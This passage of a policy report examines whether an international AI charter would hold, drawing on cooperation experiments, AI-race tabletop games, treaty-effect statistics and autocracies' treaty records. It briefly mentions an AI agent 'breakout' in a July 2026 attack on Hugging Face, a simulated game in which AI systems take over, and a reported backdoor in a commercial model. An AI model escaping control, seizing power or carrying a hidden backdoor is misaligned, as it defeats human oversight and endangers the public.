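The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The figures for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so the later paper probably reuses the 2012 groups. The results for the three narrower ranges are new, and they fit the prediction well.

Better information might arrive only after an agreement has begun. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people from an Australian university, who each had $40 and played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range was $84 to $156, and others that it was $108 to $132.

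Ninety per cent of the fully informed groups would have met a threshold of $120, compared with 30 per cent of the groups that received no warning, 40 per cent of those that received the broad warning and 70 per cent of those that received the precise one. Each version had ten groups, so even the gap between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only a fifth of the precisely warned groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

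For AI, nobody knows what level of capability would make a catastrophe possible, and some scientists doubt that the danger is real. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did little to narrow the range of possible levels, because it did not show how much more capable AI agents would have to be for such a breakout to be catastrophic.

Negotiators could still set an exact limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs. An exact limit would make it easier to tell who had broken the rule, but the situation would still differ from the game with a known threshold, where missing the target automatically triggers the loss. A government that exceeded a compute limit by a tenth might suffer nothing unless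 other states punished it.

Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate. They recommend incentives that do not depend on where the dangerous threshold lies, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. Another option is a technical standard that becomes more attractive as more countries adopt it, which is how the MARPOL treaty limited the oil that tankers release into the sea. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, however, groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

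Most of these players were students with a few euros at stake. The dividing line depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of preventing it, so larger sums would change the prediction only if they raised that ratio. With a range of 100 chips, the model allows cooperation once the loss reaches €95 instead of €15. A government that expected uncontrolled AI to destroy its country might therefore accept strict limits despite great uncertainty, whereas one that expected moderate damage would not.

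The success rates are much less likely to carry over to governments. The model predicted that players facing the 100–200 range would give nothing, yet they gave about half of what an average threshold required. Governments have years to negotiate and staff to advise them, but they also answer to people at home. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) came slightly closer to diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three.

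AI also differs from these games in ways that could make cooperation harder. In the games, all players' chips count toward one total, so a generous player can make up for one who gives too little, but many careful AI developers may not be able to make up for a reckless one. Players also aren't rewarded for crossing the threshold, whereas a developer might expect enormous profits or military power from a more capable system.

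### Paying to punish

In the repeated-game models, states punish a cheat by ceasing to cooperate, which also hurts those who complied. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, suggests letting cooperators penalise defectors without ceasing to cooperate. Experimenters study this with a public goods game, in which players first decide how much to put into a common pot and can then penalise each other in a second step.

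Suppose four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. If players can then spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player, the three contributors can cancel the free rider's gain of 12 by spending 4 tokens between them. But if the game ends there, they get nothing back for punishing, so a selfish player would leave the punishing to the others.

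Many people pay anyway, and the option to punish sustains cooperation in many experiments. But some players punish those who contribute most, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) studied who does this, and to whom, in groups of twelve instead of the usual four. They reshuffled the groups after every round, so a player who punished someone could not count on benefiting from that person's better behaviour later.

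Punishment also works badly when its results are unpredictable. In the online games in *The cost of noise* (2022), uncertainty about the outcome led players to spend more on punishment, but more of it fell on cooperators and cooperation did not increase. Sanctions on AI could have the same weakness, because governments that banned chip exports could not be sure whether the ban would cripple a developer or speed up the growth of its home country's chip industry.

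In *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people memorise numbers while playing a cooperation game. Those with the harder memory task stopped cooperating sooner and punished cooperators more, but did not punish free riders more. Leaders in a crisis are also overloaded, although unlike the players, they have advisers.

Comparisons between countries often find more antisocial punishment (punishment of people who cooperate) where cooperation is low. One explanation is that people bring weak civic norms into the laboratory from their own societies. But in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024), antisocial punishment rose when the experimenters raised the level of cooperation. Antisocial punishment may therefore be a cause of low cooperation rather than a result of it, and the comparisons are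 poor evidence that some countries would be unable to enforce a charter.

Whether sanctions help also depends on the structure of the problem. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran two games in Southern Europe, where earlier work had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the ordinary public goods game, sanctions damaged cooperation. In the second game, where the smallest contribution decided the result for the whole group, sanctions raised contributions substantially and players used them less. A charter would resemble the second game if one careless developer could bring disaster on everyone. But the experimenters set the price of punishing, and no player could respond with an embargo or a military threat, as a large state could.

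### Tabletop exercises on an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game simulates a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and in it the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice.

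Most games had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Of the games played in person, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

Few games produced an agreement to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply, and defecting was harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources defected. Teams would sign a treaty and continue the forbidden research in secret. Hasty deals in the final turns often ended in cyberattacks or military conflict.

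American elections also broke agreements, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat and other states stopped trusting American promises. In other games, the side that was behind attacked because it feared living under the winner's control. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required a guarantee of each state's autonomy. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

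These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they say agreements were few and defections common, but give no rates. The rules also produced some of the results. The designers had companies outpace any government that failed to act early, and scheduled an American election every second turn. Asking teams privately whether they want to defect may also encourage defection. The games are therefore better evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how often agreements would fail.

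Two games of another exercise, run by AI Futures, show how much the outcome depends on the views that organisers assign to the players. In one, an American government that took the danger very seriously led an international pause, and humans kept control. In the other, China held the same views but started only about nine months before superintelligence was due. It had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not want to stop, and even Brazil would not support its proposal for fear of opposing Washington. The AI systems won easily. Neither game assigned views that match the positions Washington and Beijing took in 2026.

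## Statistical studies of what treaties change

Researchers cannot assign states to treaties the way experimenters assign groups to the rules of a game. States choose which treaties to join, and those that join often differ from the rest in ways that would have affected their conduct anyway. Statisticians call this problem selection. Suppose 40 of a charter's 50 members test frontier models before release, but only 10 of 50 non-members do. The charter seems to have a large effect. But if 36 of those 40 already had testing laws before anyone proposed the charter, it may have led only four more to test.

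Downs and colleagues raised this objection to high compliance rates in general. Political scientists have since tried to measure how much selection matters. Their best-known dispute is over a promise about money.

### The dispute over Article VIII

Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict the currency people need to pay foreigners for imports and other current transactions. A 2000 study by the political scientist Beth Simmons covered up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for those that had not. After allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, she still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She attributed this to the credibility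 a government loses with markets when it breaks a legal promise.

Von Stein (2005) showed in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of the improvement came before countries signed. About four years before acceptance, the share of future signatories with payment restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged a country to accept the article only once it had removed most of its restrictions. Even long before they accepted, future signatories also restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

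Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore built a model with one equation for who signs and separate equations for how signatories and non-signatories behave. The model allows the unmeasured influences on signing and on behavior to be correlated. In this model, accepting Article VIII made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out governments that don't intend to comply, because qualifying takes effort.

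Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government may sign in good faith, meet an unexpected crisis, and keep its promise because its reputation is at stake. If governments improve before signing because they are preparing to join, that improvement may also be part of the treaty's effect.

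Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model, which included a marker for the years after signing. Only signatories have such years, so the marker predicts signing perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. When they ran her model without the correction for unmeasured selection, the first estimate rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her result and the original one came from other changes she had made, especially in how she allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

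Simmons and Hopkins then compared signatories with non-signatories that had similar payment restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. The estimate took account of signs of political will, such as open capital markets. They found matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

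This is better evidence of a real effect than the raw gap, but the interval is wide, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. The matched signatories had also barely improved before they signed. The IMF generally did not let a country accept the article while it still had restrictions, so some of the later improvement may be due to that condition rather than the legal promise.

An AI charter could also have an entry test, for example by admitting only states with a working law on model testing. The test would do little good if it kept out the states that host the leading developers.

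### Two hundred and twenty-four studies

Article VIII is one clause of one treaty. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined statistical research on treaties about trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

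The team excluded treaties between only two countries. Its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included planned comparisons by policy field, enforcement, number of countries and study design, so the team is less likely to have chosen them because of the results.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted the results to Z-statistics, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cut pollution by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 would score 4, while one that cut it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10 would score only 2. The scale is better at showing how clearly an effect differs from zero than how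 much good the treaty did.

Only the trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties in the other five fields had no such effects on average, and a few treaties were associated with harm. Trade treaties also had some benefits outside trade. Poirier and Hoffman report that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

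Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they provided for sanctions, according to Nautilus. One plausible reason is that countries face penalties even without formal sanctions. A country that raises tariffs can expect its partners to do the same, and investors can move their money without waiting for a court. The result may also partly reflect how easily trade can be measured, since customs offices record it routinely, while nobody can count the wars that a security treaty prevented.

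A trade agreement can also achieve its own aims at the expense of other rules. *US and EU Free Trade Agreements and implementation of policies* compares countries with and without these agreements. Those with a US agreement were 37 percentage points less likely to have fully adopted graphic warnings on tobacco. Countries choose their trade agreements too, so selection could explain some of this gap.

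### Enforcement and other design choices

The researchers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with larger effects. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

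The result agrees with what Barrett and Downs et al. derived from their models. It raises a difficulty for the September 2026 Call, which does not mention penalties.

However, states choose a treaty's design as well as whether to join it. Governments that already expect to comply have less to fear from sanctions, so they may accept them more readily. In that case, treaties with sanctions would do better even if no government ever used or feared the sanctions. What counts as enforcement is also somewhat uncertain. The protocol included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, which is broader than Poirier's later definition.

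Inspections may still be useful despite this result. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, punishment deters cheating only if the cheating is discovered soon enough. Oversight might therefore achieve little alone but still be necessary for sanctions to work, and an average effect for each treaty feature would not reveal this.

Softer methods also have supporters. After the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* cited research in which various mechanisms had secured compliance even with "soft" international law. It described self-reporting as less reliable, because governments can manipulate it, and recommended combining it with independent review.

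The synthesis also found that treaties had less effect when more countries negotiated them. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. This comparison is hard to interpret because economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, the field with the best results. The World Trade Organization also has well over a hundred members, so small numbers of countries cannot fully explain the difference.

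Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations change conduct more through publicity and contact between governments than through legal duties. Article VIII suggests another reading. If governments improve their conduct before they ratify, a study that starts at ratification will count the improvement in the "before" period.

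The synthesis is limited mainly by the research available to it. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, included because researchers had already studied them statistically. Many of the studies could suffer from the selection problem that Simmons and von Stein disagreed about, and pooling them does not remove it. An average for a field can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol.

Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater nevertheless reached a similar view of environmental treaties in a *Nature* commentary after talks on plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, they argue that many of these treaties were designed for more manageable problems and that most have not been effective. Their commentary makes an argument about institutions rather than presenting a new statistical test.

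### Did the tobacco convention reduce smoking?

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, binds 181 countries, which leaves researchers few non-members to compare with members. They can instead use earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Such a study is called a quasi-experiment because countries are not randomly assigned to join.

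Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, studied cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. These countries accounted for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. The researchers used interrupted time series analysis to test whether the yearly change in consumption per adult shifted after 2003. They also predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that had held before then.

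Neither method showed that the convention had sped up the global decline in smoking. The results were much the same when the researchers measured from 1999, when negotiations began, or from the year the convention became binding on each country. But the second method was too imprecise to distinguish a fall of 200 or 300 cigarettes per adult below the prediction from no change. In 2008 actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult above the prediction, and a difference had to exceed 364 to fall outside the model's 95 per cent range.

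The global figure also hid a difference between richer and poorer countries. By 2013, annual consumption per adult was over 1,000 cigarettes lower than predicted in high-income countries, but over 500 higher in low- and middle-income countries. The researchers suggest that the European Union's entry rules helped reduce smoking in Europe, that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable elsewhere, and that tobacco companies shifted their marketing to countries with weaker rules. A before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate such changes from the treaty's effect.

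Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, objected that most earlier evaluations relied on limiting assumptions. In their own analysis, they counted smokers instead of cigarettes and focused on people under 25, who are more likely to respond to prices and other measures. They also used ratification as the starting point for comparison and excluded China, where state-owned companies supply most of the tobacco.

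In the other 170 countries, they estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years than if earlier trends had continued. The confidence interval ran from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The share of young people who smoked was 7.5 per cent lower than projected, with a narrower interval of 4.5 to 10.6 per cent. The improvement was larger in the 23 countries where the tax share of the cigarette price also rose by at least 10 percentage points.

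The two studies disagree about the pattern across income groups as well as the total. Hoffman and Poirier's group found the best results in rich countries, whereas Paraje and colleagues found the largest falls in low-income countries and a slower decline than before in rich ones. China doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the 2019 result for global consumption held when China was excluded. The different outcomes may explain some of it, since the number of teenagers who start smoking can fall while adults who already smoke buy more. The 2024 estimates also depend on extending curved trends ten years into the future, by which time a small difference in a curve can become large.

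Researchers disagree less about the policies themselves. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 128 studies and found that taxes, smoke-free laws, health warnings and advertising bans reduce smoking. It also found weak enforcement in the vast majority of countries.

### From past averages to an AI charter

The 2022 synthesis gives negotiators a reason to doubt that a treaty will work just because many states have signed it. It also means that those who want a charter without penalties need to show why it would work. It does not give a probability that a charter would succeed, partly because nobody knows which past treaties the charter would most resemble. A charter that capped training for safety reasons would resemble a security treaty, and security treaties have had no measurable effect on average. If it also had a market access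 condition, so that only compliant firms could sell their models in member countries, it would share a feature with the trade treaties that did work.

An average over many countries is also a poor guide when two of them host most of the leading AI developers. Paraje and colleagues could exclude China and still learn something about smoking in 170 countries, but a study of an AI charter that excluded China or the United States would miss much of what the charter was meant to regulate.

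Withdrawal can also distort compliance rates. Suppose a treaty has ten members and two of them break it. If those two leave, compliance among members rises from 80 to 100 per cent, although no country's conduct has improved. This could not happen in Simmons's data, because a country cannot formally take back its acceptance of Article VIII. Other treaties allow exit. The United States, for example, left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. A fair evaluation would therefore have to follow former members as well as current ones.

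Cigarette sales can be counted every year, but a charter meant to prevent a single catastrophe would have no comparable yearly figures. Researchers would have to study intermediate results, such as how many models developers tested before release or how quickly they reported incidents. Even for tobacco, the available public estimates had been smoothed, which removes the sudden changes that researchers need for a quasi-experiment. Hoffman, Poirier and their colleagues could do their study only because of *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, a dataset compiled for it more than a decade after the convention was adopted. They think the convention should have required countries to report such data. An AI charter could require reporting from its first year and request figures for earlier years.

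## Whether non-democratic governments keep agreements

A charter covering most frontier AI would need to include China, a one-party state. If autocratic governments break agreements more readily than democratic ones, other members would need stronger safeguards against cheating, or might decide that no deal was worth having. Political scientists generally call a government autocratic if its leaders don't have to win contested elections, as in one-party communist states, military juntas and Gulf monarchies.

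### Why autocracies might cheat more

In a democracy, a journalist, an opposition politician or a company employee can expose a breach, and an independent court may order the government to stop it. In an autocracy, people who do this risk prison, so foreign governments have to rely more on spies and inspectors. According to *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?*, autocracies are less transparent than democracies because secrecy protects them from mass unrest, although they vary widely in how much economic information they publish. Secrecy delays discovery, which increases the gain from cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A secretive government also has more to lose if inspectors learn things unrelated to compliance, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman describe.

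Autocrats may also suffer less for breaking a promise. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain military crises. If voters would punish a president for making a threat and backing down, foreign governments have reason to believe the threat. A promise to keep a treaty could be more credible for the same reason, and a leader whom nobody can punish would lack that advantage.

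### What can hold an autocrat to a promise

Autocrats who expect to rule for decades have reason to care about the distant future. Their patience would help an agreement hold even if violations took longer to detect. They can also ratify a treaty without winning over an opposition party. But autocrats who fear a coup may be as impatient as politicians facing an election.

Some authoritarian leaders also answer to colleagues who can remove them. The Soviet leadership dismissed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and its grievances included his handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks gives three conditions for such accountability. Domestic groups must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and outsiders must be able to see that the leader could be punished.

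Weeks found that most types of autocracy signal resolve in military disputes as well as democracies do. The exceptions included personalist regimes, in which one leader can prevent the elite from organising, and some monarchies. New democracies also did worse. She found that democracies had seemed better at signalling resolve only because earlier researchers treated all autocracies alike.

Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found a similar division in 2014, using data on everyday interactions between governments. Single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones, which they attributed to differences in openness, leaders' accountability and leaders' freedom to change policy. But cooperation among autocracies can serve purposes that democracies would oppose. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) describe research on regional organisations whose authoritarian members work together to make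 democracy less likely.

These findings offer some reassurance about China, but less than they did when they were published. China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands. Even if senior officials could still punish him for breaking a charter, the US government might not be able to tell that they could.

Survey experiments have tested whether citizens disapprove when leaders fail to carry out threats. In a 2007 experiment by Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two experiments on China's territorial disputes, one using an invented crisis and the other reminding people of recent events. Chinese respondents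 also disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague tough talk that led to nothing, and they were more forgiving when the government justified restraint as a step towards future success.

People in China may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey, and they cannot vote Xi out if they disapprove of him. A public that dislikes weakness might also object when a leader backs down from a threat, yet applaud one who breaks a treaty that puts foreign limits on the country's AI companies. An American experiment on trade suggests that democracies have this problem too. Stephen Chaudoin found in 2014 that people who already had a view on trade barriers judged a new barrier much the same whether or not it broke an agreement. The people who objected to the broken promise were mostly those without a firm view.

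### Dictatorships and the torture convention

Many governments joined the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, and broke it. Dictatorships that tortured more were more likely to ratify it, although Downs and colleagues would expect torturers to stay out. According to one of the two torture measures in Vreeland (2008), *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, no dictatorship without torture ratified between 1985 and 1996. Those with occasional torture ratified at a rate of 3.4 per cent a year, and those with frequent torture at 5.8 per cent.

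Vreeland thinks political parties explain both the torture and the treaty signatures. A dictatorship that permits several parties tolerates some dissent, so more people test its limits and the regime tortures more of them. The same parties can press for concessions, and joining a weakly enforced treaty is a small one. Of the 119 dictatorships he studied, 46 signed, and 29 of those allowed several parties, although such regimes made up only 43 per cent of the observations.

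Multiparty dictatorships were 2.1 or 2.9 times as likely to sign in a given year, depending on which other factors he allowed for. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.15 to 3.87 and 1.25 to 6.61. When he allowed for more factors, the level of torture no longer clearly predicted signing.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that a regime that signs the convention and continues to torture is warning its opponents that it will fight to survive. The convention requires members to prosecute or extradite torturers they find on their territory, so a dictator who joins and later loses power may face trial abroad, a risk that only a leader determined to stay in office would accept.

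Chile illustrates both explanations. Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the UN Convention against Torture that year and ratified it the next. He left the presidency in 1990. British police arrested him in London in 1998, and the House of Lords later ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the convention. The British government eventually sent him home on health grounds.

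In a sample of 129 authoritarian regimes, Hollyer and Rosendorff found that regimes that later signed tortured more than those that never did, by about a third of a standard deviation on one scale. After signing, they lost power at about half the rate of similar non-signatories. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn that this does not prove signing kept regimes in power, since those that were going to survive anyway may have been more willing to sign. They also question Vreeland's account, because opposition parties would have little reason to demand a treaty that did not restrain the government.

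Democracies break the convention too. In *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, Powell and Staton find that democracies and non-democracies both routinely violate their human rights agreements. Hollyer and Rosendorff cite their count that an average of 83 per cent of signatories broke some provision of the convention each year, and that 42 per cent did so systematically.

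The convention is still a poor guide to how rivals would treat an AI charter. A government that tortures its own citizens doesn't make other governments weaker, so they have little reason to retaliate. Autocracies look better under treaties that protect foreign investors, which give partners a direct stake. They sign such treaties more readily than democracies and face fewer claims. By 2013, investors had taken India to arbitration 9 times, Canada 15 times and Mexico 19 times, but had never brought a case against Qatar, Belarus or Swaziland. These counts don't adjust for how much foreign investment each country had, and some investors may be afraid to sue an autocrat.

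Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, similarly finds that autocracies more central to the network of trade agreements start fewer military disputes. A charter whose members traded heavily with each other might benefit from the same restraint, although countries may also choose to trade with autocracies that are already peaceful.

### Which allies keep their word in wartime

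The stakes in alliances are closer to those of an AI race, because honouring an alliance can mean going to war. Early counts suggested that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. But many alliance treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and some don't require members to fight at all. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds compared what states did with what they had promised, and found they kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time.

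Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their promises, as were major powers and states whose strength or political system had changed since they signed. China is an autocracy, but both China and the United States are major powers, and a breakthrough in AI could change either country's strength within a few years.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reach the opposite conclusion about democracies. They accept that democratic alliances last longer, but an alliance may last because nobody has had to honour it. Majorities in a democracy shift, so the voters and politicians who must bear the burden of a war may not be the ones who promised to fight it. Gartzke and Gleditsch find that democracies are less likely than non-democracies to intervene when an ally is in a conflict. Leeds's method seems better suited to measuring compliance,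 because it separates a broken promise from a promise that did not apply.

Democracies may also make promises that are easier to keep. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders expect severe consequences for a violation, so they prefer limited or flexible commitments. Democracies' compliance may therefore partly reflect easier promises, a problem that Downs and colleagues raised about all high compliance rates. Audience costs could make a democracy more likely to comply with an AI charter but less willing to accept a strict one.

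More recent work gives domestic institutions a smaller role. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) attributes democracies' higher rate of honouring alliances to states' strategic situations and their opportunities to back out. Democracies have often faced easier circumstances. Nieman and Gibler point out that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland increased its military budget by 60 per cent despite an American pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory. The Polish government evidently did not want to rely solely on a fellow democracy's promise.

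### Democracies that leave

Democracies more often abandon agreements openly. Withdrawal is usually lawful, because most treaties let a member leave after giving notice, but it can still deprive the other members of most of what they bargained for.

Several American withdrawals followed a change of president. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and in March rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which the Clinton administration had signed but never sent to the Senate. In December he gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement limiting American and Soviet missile defences. The Senate had approved that treaty, but Bush left it without a vote in Congress, so ratification gives little protection against withdrawal by a later president.

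American membership in the Paris Agreement has followed elections even more closely. The United States left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026. Canada has also reversed its position after a change of government. A Liberal government ratified Kyoto in 2002, and a Conservative one gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, when Canada's emissions were far above its target.

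The United States was the first to abandon the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the reverse of what the case against autocracies would predict. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its commitments. Iran stayed within the limits on enriched uranium for about another year before exceeding them. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, which made it easier for an American president to leave.

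Some treaty exits have causes other than elections. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which had never joined the convention and had invaded Ukraine three years earlier. Large parliamentary majorities supported leaving. Finland later helped launch the September 2026 Call, so its exit suggests that even governments committed to international rules may leave a treaty if a dangerous neighbour stays outside it.

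Autocracies leave agreements too. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017. The Soviet Union and Russia broke arms-control agreements while remaining parties to them. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they do not show whether autocracies leave more often than democracies.

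*Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)*, a Stockholm University research project, is collecting broader data. It starts from the observation that several democracies have reduced their support for international organisations while autocracies have increased their commitments. Scholars at its May 2025 workshop concluded that autocracies appear to cooperate more than earlier theories suggested. They also wanted more research outside human rights, the subject of much of the existing evidence.

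Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating in one respect, because the other members know at once and can respond. But a state that expects its partner to withdraw can have more reason to cheat. Suppose two states have the payoffs from the earlier example, and the treaty has an even chance of surviving each four-year American presidential term. If that risk is spread evenly over the term's sixteen quarters, the treaty has about a 0.96 chance of surviving each quarter. If both states receive P after the treaty ends, the other state's effective weight on the next quarter falls from 0.9 to about 0.86, and the longest detection lag at which it would still comply falls from six quarters to four. Faster detection would therefore have to offset the risk that American elections pose to the treaty, as well as Chinese secrecy.

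### Who resists control of AI

Governments' positions on AI in 2026 do not closely follow regime type. Hindustan Times reported that the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan were among the September Call's first signatories, and Bahrain backed both that Call and France's Paris Call. Six of the eight prominent countries missing from the September Call's first list are democracies, including the United States, which rejects any global control of AI. A country's absence from the list does not necessarily mean it opposed the Call, since France was promoting its own declaration.

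A country's position in the AI race is a better predictor of whether it signed than its form of government. Neither of the two leading AI powers signed. The United States objects to shared control and China to a slower pace, in each case the restraint that would hurt it most. Most of the signatories would give up much less. The UAE is a partial exception, because it has invested heavily in its own models and data centres, though it depends on American chips.

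This compares only two leading powers, one democratic and one autocratic, so it cannot separate the effect of leading in AI from the effect of being a great power. All five permanent members of the Security Council were missing from the first list, including Russia, which is not a leader in AI.

The United States' position in the AI race also doesn't explain why its policy changed. It was already ahead in 2024, when the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and held official talks with China about AI. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the two governments did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks.

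Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds inconsistencies on both sides. The United States wants to discuss shared dangers while expanding export controls and sanctions, and China asks for substantive technical talks but has not published a clear agenda. Each also distrusts the other's products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, while American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A more democratic China would not necessarily remove these suspicions, since they also arise from military and commercial rivalry.

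The UAE, Kazakhstan and Bahrain have signed the Call, which shows that autocracies will endorse international oversight of AI in principle. But the Call creates no legal duties, so signing it does not show that these governments would obey such oversight. Vreeland notes that far more dictatorships joined the torture convention than accepted its optional provision letting a UN committee consider complaints against them, which gives some reason for caution. A harder test for the autocratic signatories, as for the United States and China, would be whether they let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

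## Inspection, cheating and withdrawal in weapons treaties

States have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants, chemical depots and missile bases for decades. Weapons treaties resemble a limit on frontier AI more than tobacco taxes or currency rules do, because each member gives up something that a rival might secretly keep.

### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

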